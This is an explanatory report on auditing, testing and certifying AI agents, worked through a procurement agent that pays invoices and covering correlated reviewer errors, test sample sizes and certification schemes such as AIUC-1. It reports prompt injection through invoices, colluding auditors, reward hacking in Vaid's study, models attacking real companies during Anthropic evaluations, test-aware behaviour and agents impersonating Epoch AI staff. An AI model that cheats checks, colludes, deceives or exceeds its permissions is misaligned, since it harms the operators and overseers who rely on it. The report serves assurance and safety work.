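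The 90% is an assumption, but some evidence suggests that it is not extreme. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same small Mistral model, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks where at least one failed. If the two failed equally often, each failed on about 95% of the tasks that the other failed. An auditor with that much overlap would catch only about 5% of the agent's misses, or 3% after allowing for the chance of reporting. The comparison is rough because these agents were doing tasks, not auditing, and a bad handover can itself make the second agent fail.

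### How many reviewers a panel is worth

The audit team could respond by adding more AI reviewers. Whether that helps depends on the same correlation. If *n* reviewers make unrelated errors, the variance of their average verdict is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, so it shrinks steadily as the panel grows. If each pair's errors have correlation *r*, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. Setting this equal to the variance for a smaller panel of independent reviewers gives the effective number of reviewers:

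*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/*r*. A thousand reviewers are equivalent to no more than two independent ones when *r* is 0.5, and to about 1.1 when *r* is 0.89, as in the same-family example.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine AI models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. On a different task, choosing the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.44, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99 votes.

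Even when all nine agreed on the sentence task, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The panel beat its best single member on only one dataset, by a negligible 0.2 percentage points. An auditor who treated nine matching AI verdicts as near-certain would be seriously overconfident. However, the effective number measures how much independent information a panel holds and does not predict the accuracy of its majority vote. Both tasks were short classification problems, so errors could be more or less correlated in an audit of payment logs.

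This problem seems to persist in newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each was right more than 90% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.41 independent votes.

Choosing the second model from a different company may therefore help less than expected. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's own models (0.40), and Kohli found only a small difference. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment, switching to a different model reduced shared failures, but choosing one from a different vendor did not reduce them further. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judges to check product labels, reports a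 larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, but the 21 judges were still worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

Mixing strong and weak models helped more in Hossain and colleagues' tests, where adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83. On the same benchmark, the mixed panel's majority vote was still slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models from different companies (91.5% against 93.3%), though it was more accurate on another benchmark. Reviewers with independent errors are useful only if they are also reasonably good.

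A more reliable way to avoid shared failures is to check rules with ordinary software where possible. A short program can compare each account number with the list of confirmed accounts, and a hidden instruction in an invoice can't make it skip one. The program would have caught the 4,900-euro payment. It can still fail together with the agent if both use the same corrupted supplier file, or if the people who wrote the program and configured the agent misunderstood the policy in the same way.

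Ghanem and Al-Bander note that engineers met this problem long before AI. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programs written independently to the same specification failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Safety engineers now estimate what share of failures will have a common cause, and expect about 0.5% to 5% for well-diversified electronics. Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate that the share for Kohli's panel is 46%.

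### What a different auditor would find

Ghanem and Al-Bander compare eight set-ups on four faults. In the first, a hidden instruction in a supplier's note stops the agent from raising a warning. The others are a duplicate invoice with altered payee details, an operator who rewrites the log afterwards, and an auditing agent that secretly cooperates with the agent it audits. The table gives the calculated chance that an audit finds and reports each fault if the agent missed it. The grades are listed in the order control, shared components, evidence.

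| Set-up | Grades | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reports on itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| External firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% |
| Proposed minimum for high-risk uses | 2, 2, 2 | 45.8% | 45.8% | 90.0% | 45.8% |
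| Internal team, different software, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
| External firm, different software, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% |
| Regulator's auditor, different software, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Regulator's auditor, different software, attested records | 3, 3, 3 | 85.9% | 100% | 100% | 85.9% |

These percentages follow from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, not from measurements of deployed agents. For grades 0, 1, 2 and 3, the common share of misses is 90%, 70%, 46% and 5%, and the chance that the auditor reports a fault it has found is 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 1. Under other plausible values, the 5.9% for the internal team ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The 77.3% for the external firm drops to 45.8% if ordinary software does not reduce shared failures on hidden instructions and secret cooperation.

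The comparisons between rows are more useful than the percentages themselves. Hiring an outside firm that runs the same model family as the agent raises the chance of finding a hidden instruction from 5.9% to 8.9%. Keeping the audit in-house but changing the software and securing the records raises it from 5.9% to 51.6%. If these assumptions are roughly right, the manufacturer should change the auditor's software and secure the records before paying for an outside firm. An outside firm would still be valuable if the finance director is the problem, since an internal team might find the fault and keep quiet.

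The zeros in the first row follow from the assumption that an agent's review of itself contributes nothing. The zeros in the two rows with the provider's logs follow from the assumption that an auditor with only those logs can never detect a rewritten log or secret cooperation. The second assumption seems too strict for payments, because comparing the log with the payment service's statement would still reveal a deleted transfer.

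The calculation also leaves out anything the human auditors find through their own checks, so the 5.9% describes only the second AI's contribution. Because it leaves out the drawbacks of false alarms too, it may make additional auditing look better than it is in practice.

### Criticism of the calculation and the lowest-grade rule

Taiko Toeda reran Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations and disputed their claim that there is a fixed limit to what a large panel can catch. In their model, all reviewers of a given kind miss some of the same faults, so adding reviewers soon stops helping. Toeda pointed out that the same correlation between pairs of reviewers could arise if faults simply varied in difficulty. With a 10% miss rate and a correlation of 0.44, two reviewers would miss 4.9% of faults under either explanation. Nine reviewers would miss 4.6% if they all miss some of the same faults, and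 0.9% if faults vary in difficulty. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept the point and now treat their limit as the highest value consistent with the data. Telling the two explanations apart would require testing panels of at least three reviewers on faults that are already known.

The lowest-grade rule treats grades on three separate scales as comparable, but a 2 for control may not be worth as much as a 2 for evidence. In the table, the internal team with different software and attested records gets an overall grade of 1 because it reports to the people it audits. The proposed minimum for high-risk uses gets a 2, but its worst case is 45.8%, compared with 51.6% for the internal team. A buyer who insisted on grade 2 would therefore reject the set-up with the better worst case in the model.

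Averaging the three grades would be worse than taking the lowest. Across all 64 possible combinations, the average overstated an audit's worst-case performance in 92% of cases, compared with 27% for the lowest grade. Multiplying the grades overstated it in 16% of cases but understated it more. Ghanem and Al-Bander no longer claim that the lowest grade is the best predictor, but they keep it partly because it is easy to read and points to the weakest part of the audit. They recommend that every report publish all three grades, which seems right, since the overall grade alone hides large differences.

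### Genuine but incomplete records

A record can be authentic and still mislead an auditor. Suppose the document scanner reads only the first page of each invoice, and one supplier prints its new bank details on page two. The harness fingerprints the scanned text, the payment service signs its receipt, and every integrity check succeeds. The auditor then wrongly concludes that the invoice contained no bank details.

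Joel Hillier of Certisyn, a verification company, found a real example when applying the grades to the company's own records. Certisyn had fingerprinted material at 3,413 public web addresses. Hillier had to exclude 82 of them because the software might have read only part of the content. In 74 of those cases, it had stopped exactly at its size limit of about 8.4 million bytes. The fingerprints were correct, but only for the part the software had read.

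Ghanem and Al-Bander responded by adding a statement of scope to each important record. The statement covers whether the reading finished, which set of items the record came from, and what was left out and why. They keep it separate from the evidence grade because better protection against tampering does not make a partial record complete. If the manufacturer's auditor receives logs for 380 of the 400 payments with no explanation for the missing 20, their opinion should cover only those 380.

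### AI auditors and the person who signs

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, takes a more favourable view of one AI checking another. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which covers the AI tools accountants use to audit a company's books, recommends having one model review another's work. It adds that even the same model can provide "meaningful review" if its instructions give it different priorities the second time. Ghanem and Al-Bander would give a same-model reviewer a grade of 0 for shared components.

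The two positions can be reconciled. A model's output varies between attempts, so a second pass may well catch a misread digit or a forgotten invoice. It is much less likely to catch a mistake the model makes every time. The FRC's advice is reasonable for improving a draft, but an auditor shouldn't present the second pass as independent confirmation.

Ghanem and Al-Bander let AI systems gather evidence and suggest findings, but only a named person with the authority to withhold the opinion may sign it. Accountancy has a similar rule. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* leaves the firm and the partner in charge fully responsible for audit quality, whatever tools they use. *AI related risks in audit*, from the professional accountancy body ACCA, reports a joint statement by UK accountancy bodies that the accountant's personal responsibility is likewise undiminished.

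One practical reason for this rule is that a person can face consequences for a careless opinion. A client can sue an accountant and a professional body can expel one, but neither can do this to a model. A person who redoes some of the checks is also less likely than another model to make the same errors as the agent. By Kohli's estimate, ten people judging the same sentences were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine AI models.

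But a signature doesn't guarantee that anybody checked the work. People tend to accept a machine's output, a risk the FRC lists as automation bias. If the head of internal audit reads only the second agent's summary and signs, the audit still depends entirely on an AI that would miss most of the errors the first one misses. The signatory should at least check some payments personally, starting from the original invoices.

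### Checking every payment or a sample

A small operator can afford to have an AI review every action its agents take. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), which looks for risks that appear only in the context of an agent's earlier actions, reports a cost of about $0.0028 per audited action and a median delay of 430 milliseconds. At that price, auditing an agent that makes 1,000 tool calls a month costs $2.80. A company whose agents take a hundred million actions a month would pay $280,000, and might prefer to check risky actions as they happen and audit only a sample of the rest.

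Checking only selected actions takes less computation than checking them all, but misses more unsafe runs. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, compared the two approaches on 149 recorded runs of workplace agents, 81 of them unsafe. An AI auditor that examined every action detected 81.5% of the unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe ones. When simple rules first picked out suspicious actions, the auditor detected 72.8% of the unsafe runs, raised false alarms on 5.9% of the safe ones, and used 69% fewer tokens.

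This depended on good selection rules, and the detection rate was only 37.0% before an AI model refined them on practice data. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because the refined system raised false alarms on 24.2% of a separate set of 33 safe runs. In five of the ten unsafe runs that only the full audit caught, the rules had skipped the revealing action. Two of those five actions were browser clicks, which the log identified by number without recording the button's text.

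The manufacturer can't assume that an AI auditor would also detect 81.5% of its own agent's bad payments. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an AI judge's error rate can depend on the records it reads, so a rate measured on one agent may not hold for another. It recommends having someone audit a random sample in which each item's chance of selection is known. Suppose the AI flags 20 of the 400 payments and passes 380. A person could check all 20 and a random tenth of the rest, which is 38 payments. If 2 of those 38 were violations, the best estimate would be about 20 violations among the 380 passed payments, although with such small numbers the true figure could be much higher or lower.

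People are slower and more expensive, so the size of their sample matters. If a fraction *f* of payments break a rule, the chance that a random sample of *n* payments contains at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes checking that people understand the research AI systems do for them, uses a failure rate of 25%. At that rate, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure.

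A payment agent should fail much less often. If 5% of the manufacturer's payments broke the rule (20 out of 400), the auditor would need to sample 59 for a 95% chance of including at least one violation. At 15 minutes per payment, this would take about 15 hours, compared with 100 hours for all 400. If the auditor recognised only 80% of the violations they checked, they would need to sample 74. The formula slightly overstates the required sample when the total is only 400, but the sample still has to grow quickly as violations become rarer. If only 4 of the 400 payments broke the rule, the auditor would have to check about 211.

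These samples can show that a problem exists, but they are poor at finding a particular payment. If the 4,900-euro payment were the only violation in March, a random sample of 59 would have about a 15% chance of including it. Auditors can improve their chances by adding payments that look risky, such as those to new accounts or just below the approval limit. *Comprehension Audits* also proposes mixing risk-based and random selection, because trends over time are meaningful only if part of the sample is random.

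The FRC warns that AI checks of a whole set of records may be less conclusive about each item than traditional detailed work on a sample. This is a good reason to check different rules by different methods. A simple program can compare all 400 account numbers with the confirmed list in seconds, and would find the stray payment. The auditor's time is better spent on questions a program cannot settle, such as whether the agent treated competing suppliers fairly.

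## Testing an agent before certifying it

An audit finds the 4,900-euro payment only after the money has gone. Before the manufacturer starts using a new version of its agent, it can run the agent on prepared invoices in a copy of its systems and count how often it breaks a rule. Anyone who certifies the agent will need similar evidence. Even if the agent passes every test, the result only puts an upper limit on how often it could fail, and establishing a low limit takes thousands of tests.

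### The rule of three

Suppose the agent mishandles a fraction *p* of invoices, and the test invoices are an independent random selection of the ones it will meet at work. The chance that it gets *n* in a row right is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 95% confidence, the tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

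*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an agent passes all of n tests, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its failure rate at about 3/n. This estimate is slightly too high for small samples. For 20 clean tests it gives 15%, whereas *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports an exact limit of 13.9%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a limit of 1 in 100 requires 299 clean tests, 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995, and 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000.

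At a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 actions, an operator whose agents take 10,000 actions a day could have ten failures every day. The manufacturer's agent makes 400 payments a month, so the same limit would allow about five bad payments a year. The true rate could be far lower, but 3,000 clean tests are too few to establish that.

The 95% describes the test procedure, not the probability that a particular agent is safe. If 20 vendors each submitted an agent that fails once in 1,000 actions, on average one of them would pass all 2,995 tests. A vendor that repeated the whole set of tests 14 times with such an agent would have about an even chance of getting at least one clean run to show its customers. The tester should therefore set the number of tests in advance and report every run.

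Any failure raises the number of tests required. To support a failure-rate limit of 1 in 1,000, a tester who allows for one failure needs about 4,740 tests, and one who allows for two needs about 6,300. If the manufacturer repairs the agent after a failure, the count starts again because the repaired agent is a different agent.

A test result of "no failures" means only that the checker recognised none. If the checker recognises 80% of rule violations, 3,000 clean tests support an upper limit of 1 in 800 on the violation rate.

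### What counts as one test

Testers often write a template, such as an invoice with unexpected new bank details, and generate variants by changing the supplier, the amount and the wording. An agent that handles one variant correctly will probably handle most of the others, so the variants provide less information than the same number of independent tests. Testers can correct for this within each template the same way they would for a panel of reviewers with correlated errors.

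Suppose 3,000 tests come from 100 templates, and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.3. The 30 variants of each template then count as 30/(1 + 29 × 0.3), or about 3.1, independent tests. The whole set counts as about 310 independent tests, and the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. Adding variants would hardly help, because at this correlation a template never counts as more than 3.3 independent tests. If the same 3,000 tests were spread over 1,000 templates, they would count as 1,875. The manufacturer should therefore spend its money on testing new situations before it tests new wordings.

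Kaur warns that this correction is only an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly. With the beta-binomial, a standard model, the 100-template test gives a limit of about 1 in 220, which is better than 1 in 100 but far from 1 in 1,000. The tester can't estimate the correlation from a clean run, because every result is the same, and has to assume a value or take one from an earlier version of the agent that sometimes failed.

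When an expert tries a hundred ways of fooling an agent, each building on the last, Kaur counts them as one trial. Kaur also gives an example of mixed units from the published description of Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. The testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful response. Users receive individual responses, but a reader can't work out what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful.

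Harm that takes several steps is even harder to count. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a task with four hurdles, where testers start the agent at each hurdle ten times and it fails every time. They calculate, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent could make 169 attempts at single hurdles in real use before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, if every failure sends it back to the beginning. If it keeps its progress, it could make only 10. The risk grows in proportion to the number of attempts in the first case and roughly with the fourth power of that number in the second. An agent whose harness lets it keep notes and files between attempts may be closer to the second case. The calculation assumes that the agent is no better at each hurdle in real use than it was in the test.

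### Failures too rare for an ordinary test

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents of unauthorised access to real companies' systems. These took place in six runs, but the four in which a model attacked the same company count as one incident.

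Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a 3,000-run test would have about an 88% chance of producing no such run. A tester would need roughly 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed, which brought the total to seven runs. The seventh run was outside the original set of 141,006, so dividing seven by that number would give the wrong rate. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The Next Web points out that almost no other developer could search on this scale, and that Anthropic still took until August to find the January incident.

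The runs weren't independent. All of them used environments from one outside partner, Irregular, with internet access left open by mistake. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the public disclosures to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic says its first three incidents each had a different fictional scenario. Either way, the runs shared a cause, so the rate of 1 in 23,500 applies to those tests and can't be applied to an agent that pays invoices.

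An average over many runs can also hide a situation in which failure is common. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that, like the originals, could not be solved within the permitted systems. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. An automated tester was trying to provoke harm, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed exercise would produce. But at a rate of 31%, there is only about a 2% chance that ten runs would all miss the problem. A few tests of the right situation can reveal more than thousands of ordinary ones, but only if testers think to include it. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests had never included a situation like this one.

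### Changes after the test

A test result applies to one combination of model, instructions and tools, and small changes to the instructions can affect it a great deal. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty automatic check that they could pass only by cheating. When the instructions included a sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible checks, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group without that sentence. Both groups had the same rule against cheating.

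A new model can be safer overall but less safe in a particular situation. When Anthropic replayed three transcripts from the moments before its models had taken harmful actions, the newer Claude Opus 5 generally backed off more often than the original models, but in one transcript it did so less often.

Repeating the full test after every change takes a lot of work. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of one agent as it changed over time, notes that a single test item may require a complete run with browsing, tool calls and several exchanges. It compares ways to reduce this work, such as reusing old results or running a fixed subset of tests. A subset of 300 might reveal a large deterioration, but passing all 300 would only support a claim that the agent fails at most 1 time in 100. The manufacturer couldn't use that result to renew a claim of 1 in 1,000.

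An attacker who can interfere with an agent may also wait until it has its certificate. The agent then behaves normally throughout the test, so the tester has nothing to detect. Singh (2026) analyses this case in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* and compares it to the devices that made some cars meet emissions rules only during inspections.

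Suppose the certificate permits *H* further actions without inspection, the attacker raises the failure rate from *p* to *v*, and an agent under no attack passes the test with probability *s*. The expected number of extra failures is then:

*H* × (*v* − *p*) × *s*

For 1,000 payments, a rise in the rate of bad payments from 0.1% to 5%, and a pass probability of 95%, the loss is about 47 extra bad payments. The number of tests doesn't appear in the formula, so a longer test would not reduce the loss unless it made honest agents less likely to pass. Continued monitoring can reduce it. In one of Singh's experiments, a monitor that could permanently withdraw permission cut violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 assigned tasks, although the agent also carried out fewer tasks.

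### Models that recognise a test

Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested. Anthropic reported two examples in June 2026 in its system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Mythos 5 recognized tests at a significant rate but did not always mention this in its reasoning, so a tester who searches the reasoning for such remarks will miss some cases.

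The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, which would make a clean result less informative. Anthropic's simulated exercise suggests that a model can also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested, which would make a test overstate the risk. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had stated that the systems or the people in them were fake. They were fake, so Anthropic is unsure how often the models would take such actions in real systems.

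A tester also cannot rely on what a model says it believes. Anthropic at first accepted that its models had attacked real companies because they thought the companies were simulated. When it later edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model usually carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed. In September, it raised its risk rating for catastrophic harm caused by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

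Realistic test material may reduce the problem. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the test prompts might still resemble real attacks. The manufacturer could narrow this gap by replaying old invoices, with their original spelling mistakes and missing pages, and changing only the detail under test. It should also compare the failure rate in tests with the rate that auditors find in real payments.

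### Agents in groups

An agent that passes every test alone may fail when it works with others. In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Among agents that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the shared record still cheated. Cheating also carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. This difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

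Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty check. Most of the agents ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty check in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So the effect depends heavily on the model, and nobody has shown that it extends to invoices. Still, if the manufacturer's agents can read one another's past payments, it would be sensible to test them with a wrongly accepted payment in the history.

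Teams of agents can also do worse than a single agent without a bad example. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to balance missed cases against a cost limit, and could not meet both targets. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by a team of nine agents than for programs written by one agent. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's team scored 3 points lower on safety than a single agent. A small gap on one task therefore doesn't show that the gap will be small on another.

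On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to try the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix a harmful result when they found one. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, averaged across the models, but they explained the news results less well. Reviewing one another's work didn't reliably help. The most effective remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and to write down the safety requirements for everyone. The study used only Claude models, so the remedy may not work as well with other models. A certifier can avoid predicting such effects by testing the whole team as the operator will run it.

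### How a red team chooses its tests

A red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before somebody else does. It can start its list of possible harms with the agent's permissions, working out the worst use of each tool. It can then add harms based on the operator's rules and on incidents with other people's agents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from an independent evaluation organisation, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and used some form of deception. Anthropic has turned its own incidents, and one at OpenAI, into standing tests for new models.

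The red team then needs a situation that could produce each harm and a definition of failure that a checker can apply. Part of the list for the procurement agent might look like this:

| Harm | Test situation | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to an unconfirmed account | The supplier file has no bank details and the deadline is close | A payment request for any account not in the file |
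| Payment without approval | An invoice is above the limit and the approver is away | Smaller requests that add up to the invoice |
| Leak of confidential prices | A supplier asks what its competitor charges | A competitor's price in any outgoing message |
| Working around a refusal | The payment service keeps rejecting a valid invoice | Use of a tool or credential outside the task |

Three of these situations, all but the question about a competitor's price, leave the agent with no permitted way to finish, like the exercise missing from Anthropic's earlier tests. In those three, the agent should stop and ask a person.

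A skilled red team can learn more from a few campaigns than from thousands of fixed prompts, but only if its methods succeed much more often against unsafe agents than against safe ones. Kaur describes a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of safe ones. If that campaign fails, the odds that the agent is unsafe drop by a factor of nine (0.9/0.1). If it instead succeeded against 85% of safe agents, a failure would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5 (0.15/0.1). To estimate the success rate against unsafe agents, the team has to try its methods on an agent known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report the result.

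Some harms are too rare for any affordable test to detect reliably. Kaur calculates that if a failure happens less than about 1.4 times in 100,000, even 100,000 tests without that failure would not halve the odds that the agent has that failure rate rather than one half as high. The manufacturer would do better to prevent such a failure or limit the damage it can do, for instance by having the payment service enforce a daily maximum.

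Tests can harm outsiders. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that in October 2026, agents in another organisation's evaluation probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data. A red team should check that its test environment is closed before the first run, and watch the network while the agents work.

### What a test claim should state

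A buyer can't judge the statement "our agent passed 3,000 safety tests" without knowing what the vendor tested. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading AI developers and found only one result that gave both the exact number of failures and the exact number of tests. None reported how closely the tests were related. A defensible claim about the manufacturer's agent, for the single harm of paying an unconfirmed account, could read:

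| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Version | Exact model version, instructions and harness settings, with a fingerprint of each file |
| Tools | Document scanner, order lookup and payments up to 5,000 euros; no web access |
| Task range | Invoices in euros from existing suppliers, with one agent working alone |
| Number of tests | 3,000 runs from 1,000 templates, worth about 1,875 independent tests at an assumed correlation of 0.3 |
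| Failures | None found; the checker recognised 95% of deliberately planted violations |
| Limit | Below about 1 in 600 invoices, with 95% confidence |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or earlier if the version, tools or task range changes |

The expiry date is a matter of judgement, since no formula predicts how fast suppliers, fraud and software will change. The manufacturer can work out for itself that, at 400 payments a month, the claim is compatible with up to eight payments a year to unconfirmed accounts, and that it doesn't cover an agent that shares its work with others.

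## Choosing a certificate and judging what it proves

A buyer will rarely find a test claim as complete as that one. The *2025 AI Agent Index* records what the developers of 30 prominent agents tell the public. Only four of the agents had safety documents about the agent itself, and 23 had no published results from outside testers. The researchers looked for 45 facts about each agent and couldn't find 227 of the 1,350. They couldn't find 135 of the 240 facts about safety, or 56%, compared with about 8% of the rest.

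Even among the 13 most autonomous agents in the AI Agent Index, only four have developers who disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a researcher says many developers concentrate on the safety of the language model and reveal little about the agents built on it.

Some of the 23 agents may have passed outside tests whose results were never published. The figures also describe 2025, and several vendors have since obtained certificates. A certificate lets a vendor show, without publishing the details, that an outsider has checked its agent. Suppose the manufacturer wants to replace its own procurement agent with a finished product, and the vendor sends a certificate instead of test results. The manufacturer first needs to know what kind of certificate it is.

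### Four schemes a buyer may meet

SOC 2 is the oldest of the four and the model for much of what followed. Under rules from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, an accountancy firm reports its opinion on a service company's controls, such as limits on who can reach customer data. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how a company manages its AI work. STAR for AI belongs to a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. AIUC-1 comes from a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), and is the only one of the four designed for agents.

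| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | STAR for AI | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A named agent or group of agents | A company's system for managing AI | A provider's security, privacy and AI controls | A service company's general controls |
| Tests of behaviour | Yes, plus an audit of controls | No, management only | None of its own | No, controls only |
| Who approves the auditor | AIUC | National accreditation bodies | Depends on the entry; some are self-assessments | Licensed accountants work under AICPA rules |
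| Validity | 12 months | Usually three years | Depends on the entry | No expiry date; the report covers a past date or period |
| Rechecking | Tests every three months, audit every year | Surveillance audits, usually every year | Depends on the entry | A new report, usually every year |
| Grounds for withdrawal | Missed quarterly tests; no published procedure for a failed one | Set by the certifier's procedures, which ISO/IEC 42006 requires | Depends on the entry | Nothing to withdraw; the accountant can give an unfavourable opinion |

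A vendor could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still sell an agent that nobody has tried to trick. The certificate shows that the company assigns responsibility for AI risks and reviews them. That is useful to know about a supplier, but it is little evidence that the agent will handle the next invoice correctly. The certificate's strength is that the certifiers are themselves supervised. BSI (2025), a British certification company, announced that the UK's national accreditation service had approved it to certify against the standard, as had the Dutch one. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for certifiers. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* lists in its contents surveillance, recertification, suspension, withdrawal and the calculation of audit time. Rules on audit time may make it harder for certifiers to win customers by checking less.

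The schemes are also starting to merge. In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) began letting companies that hold an AIUC-1 certificate add its mark to their entries in the alliance's registry. In October, the AICPA partnered with AIUC on a certification that Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, describes as an independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) explains that it combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1. A buyer who sees several logos on a vendor's website should therefore check whether they represent several examinations or only one.

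### How an agent earns an AIUC-1 certificate

The AIUC-1 release of 15 July 2026 contains 51 requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. AIUC attached them to its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The standard changes every quarter, so two certificates issued six months apart may be based on different requirements.

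Most requirements combine core controls with optional ones. For tool calls, the core controls restrict the agent to approved tools, check the details of each call before it runs, cap transactions, and log what the agent does. Human approval of sensitive actions is optional, as is the entire requirement to let users pause, stop or redirect the agent.

Before AIUC certifies an agent, an outside auditor checks the controls. This includes reviewing production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba (2026), one of the accredited firms. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, then reviews all the material and decides whether to certify the agent.

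Six requirements call for outside tests at least every three months:

- resistance to attacks, including prompt injection
- harmful outputs, such as bias and deception
- outputs outside the agent's intended subject
- further high-risk outputs that the vendor has defined for its agent
- invented information
- tool calls, including unauthorised actions and access to restricted data

The quarterly testing of tool calls is the most relevant of these to an agent that pays invoices. A tester might try to make the agent call the wrong payment tool or exceed its limit. This testing goes well beyond what ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2 requires, and is the best reason to prefer an AIUC-1 certificate for a product that takes actions.

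Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI security testing, reports that the test library has more than 5,000 scenarios. Many are versions of the same attack, so there are fewer independent tests than scenarios. UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, announced in March 2026 that its certified products had gone through more than 2,000 scenarios. These covered three product lines, and the announcement doesn't give the number of failures, so a customer can't calculate a failure rate for any one of them.

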